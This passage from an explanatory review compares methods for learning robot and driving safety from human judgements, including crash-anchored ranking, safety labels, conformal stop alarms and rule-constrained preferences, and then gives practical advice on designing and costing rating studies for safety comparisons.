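- Within one crash or near-crash sequence, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one.
- Any moment from a crash or near-crash sequence is riskier than any moment from ordinary driving.
- A moment becomes riskier if one measurement changes for the worse, for example if the gap shrinks or the vehicles close faster.

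The assumptions are sometimes wrong. In one recorded crash, the difference in speed between the vehicles temporarily fell, and the program's score correctly fell with it. Under the first assumption, those calmer moments would still be labeled riskier than the ones before them. The Bradley–Terry model can treat some wrong labels as noise, provided most labels are right.

If R₁ is the score of the moment labelled riskier and R₂ is the score of the other moment, the training penalty for a pair is

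ln (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the riskier moment scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Pairs get more weight when the two moments are further apart in time or the changed measurement is much worse.

These penalties leave the scale without a fixed point, so Li and colleagues added two anchor terms. One is (R − r\*)², which pulls the score at impact towards a fixed value r\*. The other applies to earlier moments in a crash or near-crash sequence and penalises any score above a limit slightly below r\*. If r\* were 10 and the limit 9, a score of 8 at impact would add a penalty of 4. At an earlier moment, a score of 9.5 would add 0.25 and a score of 6 would add nothing.

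These terms fix the dangerous end of the scale, but nothing sets the point at which driving becomes acceptable, so anyone who uses the program to warn drivers still has to choose a warning threshold. Li and colleagues compared the program with four existing risk measures over a range of thresholds, first on 100-Car sequences left out of training and then on crashes from SHRP2, a larger recording project whose data were not used in training.

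| | 100-Car, new program | 100-Car, best existing measure | SHRP2, new program | SHRP2, best existing measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-recall ROC measure | 97.06% | 83.97% | 85.85% | 76.50% |
| Average false-alarm rate it implies | 2.9% | 16.0% | 14.2% | 23.5% |
| Average warning time | 4.32 s | 3.49 s | 5.96 s | 2.63 s |

The ROC measure is the average share of ordinary sequences that cause no false alarm, taken only over thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. The new program did clearly better on both datasets, but on SHRP2 its warnings were about as likely to be correct as those of the best existing measure (93.65% against 93.70% at this level of detection).

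The warning times are somewhat optimistic for every method because Li and colleagues reported the longest average time each method achieved at any threshold where at least 90% of its warnings were correct. A carmaker would have to choose a threshold before knowing which warnings would be correct.

Dangerous sequences are also far more common in these data than on the road. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of dangerous sequences and causes a false alarm in 3% of ordinary ones. With 180 dangerous sequences and 129 ordinary ones, about 98% of warnings would be correct. If only 1 sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 warning in 330 would be correct. Someone would then have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one crash, because a ranking of risks can't determine that number.

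The method also needs recordings of real accidents. When Li and colleagues used each kind of pair alone, the ROC measure was 91% with pairs from within a crash or near-crash sequence, 90% with pairs comparing such sequences with ordinary driving, 61% with altered measurements, and only about 20% with simulated driving. A surgical version would presumably need many recordings of real injuries, such as a needle piercing a vessel.

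### Asking people whether each trajectory is safe

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a trajectory is safe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes a training method called PreSa. For each pair of short trajectories, a person chooses the one that did the task better and separately labels each one safe or unsafe. The person can therefore label the better trajectory unsafe, or label both unsafe.

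PreSa starts with a machine that imitates all the recorded trajectories. As training changes the machine's behaviour, a program calculates a score *s* for each trajectory, which is higher the more likely the machine has become to repeat it. If m is the average score, the program treats the trajectory as correctly sorted with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−y(s − m)))

where y is 1 for a safe label and −1 for an unsafe one. A trajectory that scores 3 above average therefore gets 95% if people labelled it safe and 5% if they labelled it unsafe. Training fits the machine's behaviour to the preferences while keeping the average of these probabilities above a chosen level, such as 0.95.

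Because the requirement applies to an average, a machine can meet it and still be likely to repeat a few unsafe trajectories. If 99 trajectories have a probability of 0.96 and one has 0, the average is just above 0.95.

The chosen level also doesn't measure risk, so a developer can't tell from it how safe the result will be. In simulated tasks with a known limit on unsafe behaviour, Gong and colleagues found that raising the level made the machine safer. In one drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced unsafe behaviour from 2.21 times the limit to 0.72 times. But at 0.85, the drone's unsafe behaviour was still 1.13 times its limit, while that of a rolling ball in another task was only 0.17 times its limit.

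PreSa stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 simulated tasks, in which a program supplied the preferences and labels. On the worst task, it exceeded the limit by a factor of almost six.

Gong and colleagues also collected people's answers on two simulated driving tasks, crossing a junction and making a U-turn. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, called 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for a method trained on people's overall preferences and 63% for an adapted version of Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF learns separate models of reward and harm before training the machine.

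The judges seem to have seen about 30 drives per task for each method, so the difference between 85% and 77% is about five drives and could be chance. PreSa also had more information to learn from, because people answered three questions about each pair for it and only one for the overall-preference method. Even with safety labels, about one drive in seven was unsafe, which is too many for a car at a real junction.

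Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled trajectories, a machine that sorts them well will also sort new ones from the same source well. They conclude that the machine will probably stay safe in use. But the proof doesn't cover the trajectories that a trained machine produces itself, which may differ from the recorded ones.

### Calibrating when to stop

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) offers a narrower guarantee that requires only one kind of judgement. A person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The researchers then build an alarm that copies those decisions. To do this they use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for setting a threshold that a chosen share of future cases will meet.

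Suppose the person has stopped 25 runs, and the alarm should miss no more than 20% of the runs that this person would stop. The researchers record the robot's state (such as its position, tilt and velocity) at each stop, and measure how far each state is from the most similar of the other 24. They use the 21st smallest of these 25 distances as the threshold. In later runs, the alarm sounds whenever the robot's state comes within that distance of any recorded state.

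The 21st is the right choice because a 26th stop would be equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the order from least to most isolated. It therefore has at least a 21 in 26 chance, or 81%, of falling within the threshold. This holds for any distribution of stops and any measure of similarity. A poor measure of similarity causes more false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit. Even an alarm that always sounded would meet the guarantee, because it would never miss a dangerous run.

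The 20% limit is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so an alarm built from one set of 25 stops may miss more. The limit applies only if the robot keeps acting the same way and starts from similar conditions. It also assumes the person's decisions are correct, so if the person never notices a certain danger, the alarm can miss it too and still meet the limit.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the alarm leaves time to react. An alarm counts as a success even if it sounds at the moment the person would have stopped the run. Feldman and colleagues suggest having the person stop runs early, when a collision looks imminent, or having researchers mark a state from a few moments before the failure.

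Guaranteeing a lower miss rate requires more examples of danger. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 stopped runs, and if the person stops only 1 run in 1,000, that means watching about 99,000 runs. But a higher miss rate may be acceptable for a robot that is stopped so rarely, because the chance of an unsafe run without a warning is at most the miss rate times the share of runs that become unsafe. With a 20% miss rate, that would be at most 1 run in 5,000.

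In one simulated test, a drone that didn't know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its runs. Feldman and colleagues used 25 crashes to build an alarm that was allowed to miss 20% of crashes, so about 10% of runs could end in a crash without warning. None of the 50 runs with the alarm ended in a crash. A computer had stopped the training runs at impact, so this test checked the statistics without relying on a person to recognise danger.

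### Setting safety limits before asking for preferences

Feldman and colleagues chose human feedback partly because some limits are hard to write down, such as those on how a surgical robot handles soft tissue. When engineers can write the limits down, they can impose them first and use preferences only to choose among the trajectories that meet them.

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, took this approach with a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. They used a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe area. A safety filter checks each movement that the robot's controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy

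rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If h were the clearance in metres and α were 0.5 per second, the robot could approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres away. It has to slow down as it gets closer, so it never crosses the boundary.

This reasoning assumes the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are and moves exactly as instructed. Real cameras and legs are less accurate, so the filter includes extra safety margins, set by three more numbers. In simulation, worst-case margins for camera errors made the robot too cautious to make progress.

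Cosner and colleagues therefore used a person's judgements to tune all four numbers, including α. The person compared settings on the robot's performance and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The tuning took 30 rounds in simulation and seven indoors on the real robot, with three new settings in each round.

In their model, one hidden score determines both kinds of answer. A setting with a higher score is more likely to win comparisons, and the chance that the person calls it safe is

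1 / (1 + e^(−(score − t)/c))

where t is the boundary between safe and unsafe and c measures how inconsistent the labels are. The boundary provides the fixed point that comparisons lack, although Cosner and colleagues chose t and c in advance. A single score also means that every safe setting should beat every unsafe one. Someone who prefers a fast, risky setting to a slow, safe one doesn't fit this model, whereas PreSa allows for such a preference.

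The tuned robot walked between the obstacles successfully. But one of the margins for camera errors fell from the 0.485 given by worst-case reasoning to 0.015 after the simulated rounds and to zero after the indoor ones. The proof that camera errors can't make the robot unsafe holds only if the margins meet the proof's minimum values, so it no longer covers the final setting. In effect, the person helped decide, through their preferences, how much of the safety guarantee to give up.

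In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) keep a person's preferences from weakening traffic rules. They write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. A drive's score is positive if it follows the rules and negative if it breaks them. To fit the person's preferences, a program multiplies the parts of a rule by different weights. The weights must all be positive, so they can't turn a negative score into a positive one.

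Suppose a rule requires a car to stay under a speed limit and keep a minimum distance. The score is the smaller of the two weighted margins:

| Drive | Speed margin | Distance margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who cares more about a low speed than extra distance can change the weights to put A ahead of B. No positive weights can put C ahead of either, because breaking the speed limit gives C a negative number, which stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight.

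Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people, who each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the drives followed the rules, and participants chose the drive they preferred in each pair, so they weren't judging safety. On pairs left out of training, the method predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A Bradley–Terry model that scored the drives by their general features predicted 75.7% and 88.4%.

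The researchers then took models trained on one person's choices at the stop sign and tested them on 100 pairs in which one drive broke the rule. The new method always chose the drive that kept the rule, as the mathematics ensures. The Bradley–Terry model did so in only 40% of pairs, and another standard method in 31%. Their training data contained no rule-breaking drives. After the researchers added 50 pairs with such drives, the figures rose to 87% and 100%. These results are a clear reason not to train on acceptable trajectories alone, although they come from one person and one rule.

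The guarantee is only as good as the rule. The stop-sign rule covers the car's position and speed but not other traffic, so a drive can satisfy it and still end in a collision. A strict rule can also exclude drives that people find reasonable, such as the one in Reasonable Crowd that all 14 raters chose even though the car strayed slightly over the centre line. Karagulle and colleagues used their method only to rank finished drives and left controlling a car with it to later work.

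### What people supply and what remains unproved

| Method | What people supply | What sets the limit | What remains unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring to impact | Recordings of crashes and near-crashes | A warning threshold that somebody chooses | That warnings are useful when crashes are rare |
| Preferences with safety labels | One choice and two labels for each pair | People's idea of "safe" | That the machine's own trajectories are safe |
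| Stop signals | Attention to every run until it ends or they stop it | The person's caution and a chosen miss rate | That alarms come in time and aren't mostly false |
| Barrier function with tuned margins | A model of the robot, plus choices and labels for each setting | The boundary around obstacles | That the robot is safe with reduced margins |
| Traffic rules with learned weights | Formal rules and about 50 choices per person | The rules | That a drive that keeps the rules is safe |

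On PreSa's eight tasks with simulated balls, cars, drones and walking robots, average unsafe behaviour was twice the limit with 100 pairs and slightly above it with 500. It fell below the limit with 2,000 pairs, which would require 6,000 answers from people. Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm one participant.

None of the five methods estimates how often a trajectory would injure somebody, so none can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 100,000. The most direct way to tell these apart is to count injuries over many runs. If n independent runs all end without injury, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n. The drone's 50 runs without a collision are therefore compatible with a collision rate of nearly 6%. Showing that a drive injures somebody less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without an injury. Comparisons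 can help researchers choose which trajectories are worth testing that many times.

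## How should safety comparisons be collected when errors are costly?

A team that uses comparisons to decide which trajectories to test can lose a lot from a few wrong answers. It may spend weeks testing a dangerous drive that raters liked, or train a car to copy it. A team that wants to rank 100 video clips of drives by safety has to decide what to ask, what to show, when to ask, whom to ask, and what to do when people disagree. Experiments offer some guidance on wording, display and timing, though most of them asked about overall preference rather than safety. Advice on raters, checks and disagreement rests mostly on judgement.

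### Ask about safety separately

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, asked 50 online workers to compare five programs for driving a simulated car. For each of the ten pairs, the workers said which program was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they preferred overall. They also said how much each quality mattered to their overall preference. On average, they gave collision risk 22% of the weight and speed 20%, so by their own account their overall votes reflected speed almost as much as the risk of a crash.

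One program, C, won on overall preference. Bhatia and colleagues then used the separate answers to build two mixed drivers, which switched at random among the five programs every 18 steps. They designed the first to do well on collision risk and the second to do well on both aggressiveness and collision risk. When 41 people compared the mixed drivers with the original programs, 71% preferred C to the first mixed driver, but 66% preferred the second to C (p = 0.03).

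Bhatia and colleagues take the win as evidence that separate questions can find better driving than one overall question. But a win by either mixed driver would have counted, and allowing for two attempts roughly doubles p to 0.06, which weakens the evidence. The loss matters more for a safety study, because a team that asked only about overall preference would have dropped the driver built for low collision risk. We can't tell whether that would have been a mistake, because the researchers judged the mixed drivers by overall preference and not by crashes.

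The team should ask about safety in a separate question that names the harm, such as "In which drive was somebody more likely to get hurt?" It can then ask about comfort and speed, and tell raters in advance that it will. Raters who know they can criticize a jerky drive later may be less inclined to call it dangerous. This is a guess that a small pilot could test.

### Ask for the reason

A rater's reason helps the team interpret the choice. Suppose two raters disagree about which pass by the van is safer. If one mentions the distance to the pedestrian and the other mentions oncoming traffic, they probably weigh the dangers differently. If both mention the distance to the pedestrian but choose different passes, one of them has probably misread the video.

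Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested whether it helps to ask people why they prefer one simulated drive to another. Ten people answered 20 questions about which of two drives they preferred, and another 20 that also asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice. A program learned a reward model from each set of answers. The participants then compared the resulting drives in 10 new scenes and preferred those from the model learned with reasons 74% of the time.

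Both sets had 20 pairs, but the second required twice as many answers, so some of the gain took extra work. In a pilot, people's choices were also more consistent when they gave reasons. The pilot's estimates imply that when two drives are half a unit apart in a person's hidden scores, people would pick the better one 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it. But Basu and colleagues note that their program chose different pairs for the two formats. The pairs with the extra question differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier to compare.

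Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, asked for a safety reason in particular. A person watched 500 pairs of very short clips from a simulated car race and said whether each clip was safe. Only if both were safe did the person say which one they preferred. The answers set a target for a Bradley–Terry model:

| Person's answer | Target chance that the first clip wins | Gap that fits the target |
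| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | No limit |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Both are safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

Training separates safe clips from unsafe ones more than it separates fast clips from slow ones. A car trained this way spent almost none of its time on the grass or kerb, compared with 6.3% for a car trained on preferences alone, but its average race score was lower, at 2,097 against 2,423. The safety questions added about half a second per pair. Each average covers 10 races, and both cars learned from one person's answers.

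In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious hazard in each pair, and the researchers gave each hazard a weight. When they gave grass slightly less weight than the other hazards, the car avoided other cars and nearly all the potholes but drove onto the grass more often. Giving other cars less weight also led the car into potholes, because collisions pushed it there. A team that turns reasons into weights should check whether hitting one hazard makes hitting another more likely.

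### Show what raters would otherwise miss

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first studied how 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can between two tables. Participants found it hard to settle on criteria because they didn't know how much the videos would vary. They also overlooked details; one person missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Another called the task "incredibly tedious", though it took only 15 minutes on average.

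Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool to deal with these problems. It starts with pairs that differ clearly, so people see the range of behaviour early. Buttons replay key moments, such as a collision or the can's highest point, and charts show measurements that are unusual compared with the other videos. After about every ten pairs, the tool repeats an earlier pair and displays praise if the person gives the same answer, or a suggestion to rest if they don't.

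In a test with 42 people, half used the tool and half used an ordinary screen with two videos. Everyone judged 105 pairs and 10 repeats by overall preference.

| | Ordinary screen | Labelling tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

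The differences in effort and confidence could be due to chance, but the gain in consistency is unlikely to be. If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a usual answer for each pair and departs from it at random, we estimate that people departed from their usual answer about 12% of the time with the ordinary screen and 6% with the tool.

The test measured how consistent people's judgments were, but not whether they were correct. A chart that draws attention to an irrelevant measurement could make judgments more consistent but less accurate. The tool also combined several remedies, so we don't know which of them helped.

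Asking raters whether they have missed anything is a poor substitute. Of the 21 people with the ordinary screen, 14 overlooked contact force, which the videos don't show, and 7 overlooked speed. Yet when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, they gave a neutral answer on average, as did the people with the tool.

For the 100 drives, the screen could show each car's speed and its smallest distance from other road users, with a button to replay the closest approach. A surgical version could show the needle's distance from the vessel, if the researchers can measure it. It would be sensible to show the same measurements for every clip, because raters may guess which answer the researchers expect if only some measurements are highlighted.

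### Let people report danger when they notice it

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the timing of feedback in virtual reality. Forty-four people sorted crates in a workshop while a robot fetched and carried for them, crossing the paths of two other robots. The participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. One group had to answer after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt, while the other could open the question whenever they wanted.

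| | Prompted | Volunteered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Volunteered feedback matched these answers better than prompted feedback did. In the statistical model, the slope linking feedback to perceived safety was steeper by 1.0 for volunteered feedback, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) of 0.13 to 1.9. There was only weak evidence that volunteered feedback also better reflected how close the robot came to hitting the person. The prompts didn't measurably increase mental effort.

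Coroiu and colleagues mention two other possible reasons why prompted answers were so positive. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in an approving mood. The robots also stopped automatically before they could collide, so people could reasonably call any distance "sufficient" even if it made them uncomfortable. Asking whether the robot came too close might have produced different answers.

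Participants gave feedback on one robot at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how timing affects comparisons. But it suggests that a video study could easily let raters press a key whenever something looks dangerous, then ask for the comparison after both clips have ended. The key presses would show which moments worried them. Not pressing the key shouldn't count as approval, since four other people finished the session without giving any feedback and the researchers had to exclude them.

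A system can also choose better times to ask questions. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a car that asks about its user's preferences during the drive, for example whether to slow down or overtake. This method needed fewer questions on average than either of two other methods.

### Choose raters and answers to suit the danger

No published experiment seems to have compared experts with lay raters on which of two trajectories is safer. Studies of surgical skill show that untrained raters can often agree with surgeons about short clips, but skill may be easier to see than danger. Lay raters are generally suitable when the instructions can explain the danger and the video shows it, as when a car passes close to a pedestrian. Experts are generally needed when recognising the danger takes training, as when a vessel lies under the tissue. The team could first give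 the same 50 pairs to both groups and look closely at any danger that only the experts noticed.

Raters comparing two clips should also be able to answer "equally safe" when the difference in safety is small, or "can't tell" when the video is inadequate. Kazantzidis and colleagues distinguished the two cases by letting people skip clips that were ambiguous or that the simulator had distorted.

Allowing "I don't know" answers can improve the data, according to simulations by Basu and colleagues. Letting simulated users skip the question about reasons when the features mattered about equally raised the probability that the program assigned to nearly correct reward models from 0.6 to 0.8. The probability fell to 0.23 when the program also tried to predict skips while choosing its questions.

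The team should also ask raters whether each clip is unsafe, as in the methods that train machines on safety labels. If raters call both clips unsafe, they should still say which is more dangerous. Under the scheme that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, a car that brushes the kerb would tie with one that stays on the grass. That may be acceptable for training a car to avoid both, but a ranking by danger needs to separate them. This advice is a judgement, because no study has tested it.

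### Check the answers that matter most

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how wrong answers affect a car trained on them. They first falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips stayed on the road. The car trained with safety questions still kept almost entirely to the road. When they instead falsified answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip, every method eventually failed, though the car trained with safety questions held up somewhat until about 10% of those answers were wrong.

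A second person judged the same pairs. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. Both results support spending more effort on pairs where somebody has reported a danger than on pairs of harmless drives.

Several routine checks take so little effort that they are worth using even without direct evidence that they improve safety data. The team can counter position bias by showing each clip on the left to half the raters and on the right to the other half. When a rater sees a pair again, the clips should swap sides, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

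Suppose each rater also gets ten pairs with known answers and has to answer at least nine correctly. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, while a careful rater who makes mistakes 5% of the time has about a 91% chance. The known answers should come from facts, such as a collision in one of the clips. If they come from majority opinion, the check may remove people who noticed a danger that others missed.

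### Keep disagreement in the dataset

Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a hidden danger, such as a cyclist behind a van. A majority of five raters will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one of them will notice it 83% of the time. A team that keeps only the majority verdict will therefore usually discard a warning that at least one rater gave.

Acting on every warning means acting on many false alarms. If each rater wrongly reports a danger in 5% of harmless clips, at least one of five raters will do so in 23% of them. A reasonable compromise is to have an expert review every clip that receives a warning, without treating the warning itself as proof of danger.

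Disagreement can also reflect people's values. Bıyık reports a driving study in which most participants had similar preferences, but one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car maintained its speed. These were overall preferences, and a majority vote would have hidden both. A developer needs to know about them before training a car on the answers, even if the developer chooses not to follow them.

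The dataset should therefore record every vote, along with the rater, the position of the clips, the time taken, the reason and any reported danger. If it stores only the majority choice, researchers can't recover the individual votes later.

### Work out the cost

The team needs 500 of the 4,950 possible pairs if each clip is to appear in 10 of them. With five raters per pair and one minute per answer, the work takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours.

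| Plan | Answers | Rater time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five raters compare every pair | 24,750 | 412 hours |
| Five raters compare 500 pairs | 2,500 | 42 hours |
| Five raters score every clip, one minute each | 500 | 8 hours |
| Five raters score every clip, half a minute each | 500 | 4 hours |

In one minute, a rater can watch two clips of 20 to 25 seconds and think briefly. Lyu and colleagues' participants took 12 to 16 seconds per pair, but their clips lasted at most 8 seconds. If a more detailed screen slowed raters by 39%, as it did in that study, the 42 hours would become 58.

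If the same five people judged all 500 pairs, each would work for more than eight hours. Many participants in the test by Lyu and colleagues felt overwhelmed by a task that took about half an hour. It would therefore be better to recruit 25 people to judge 100 pairs each, and to split their work into several sessions. Choosing pairs adaptively could reduce the number of answers needed, but the team would still need some random pairs to check the resulting scores.

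Ratings take less time than comparisons. With the variances from the earlier example, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.91 once the researcher has removed rater offsets. Even if one rating had a reliability of only 0.38, as in the kidney study, averaging ratings from 15 raters would raise the reliability to 0.90 and take 25 hours. Comparisons would take 42 hours, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce errors that would remain after averaging more ratings. The team can test this by trying both formats on 20 clips whose danger it has already measured in many simulated runs.

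If neither format clearly does better in the pilot, the team could combine them. Five raters would first score all 100 clips for safety, which takes about 8 hours. Then they would compare every pair among the 20 clips closest to the cut-off for further testing. Those 190 pairs would take about 16 hours, bringing the total to 24 hours. No experiment has tested this plan, but it uses the slower method only for the clips where a small error could change the decision.
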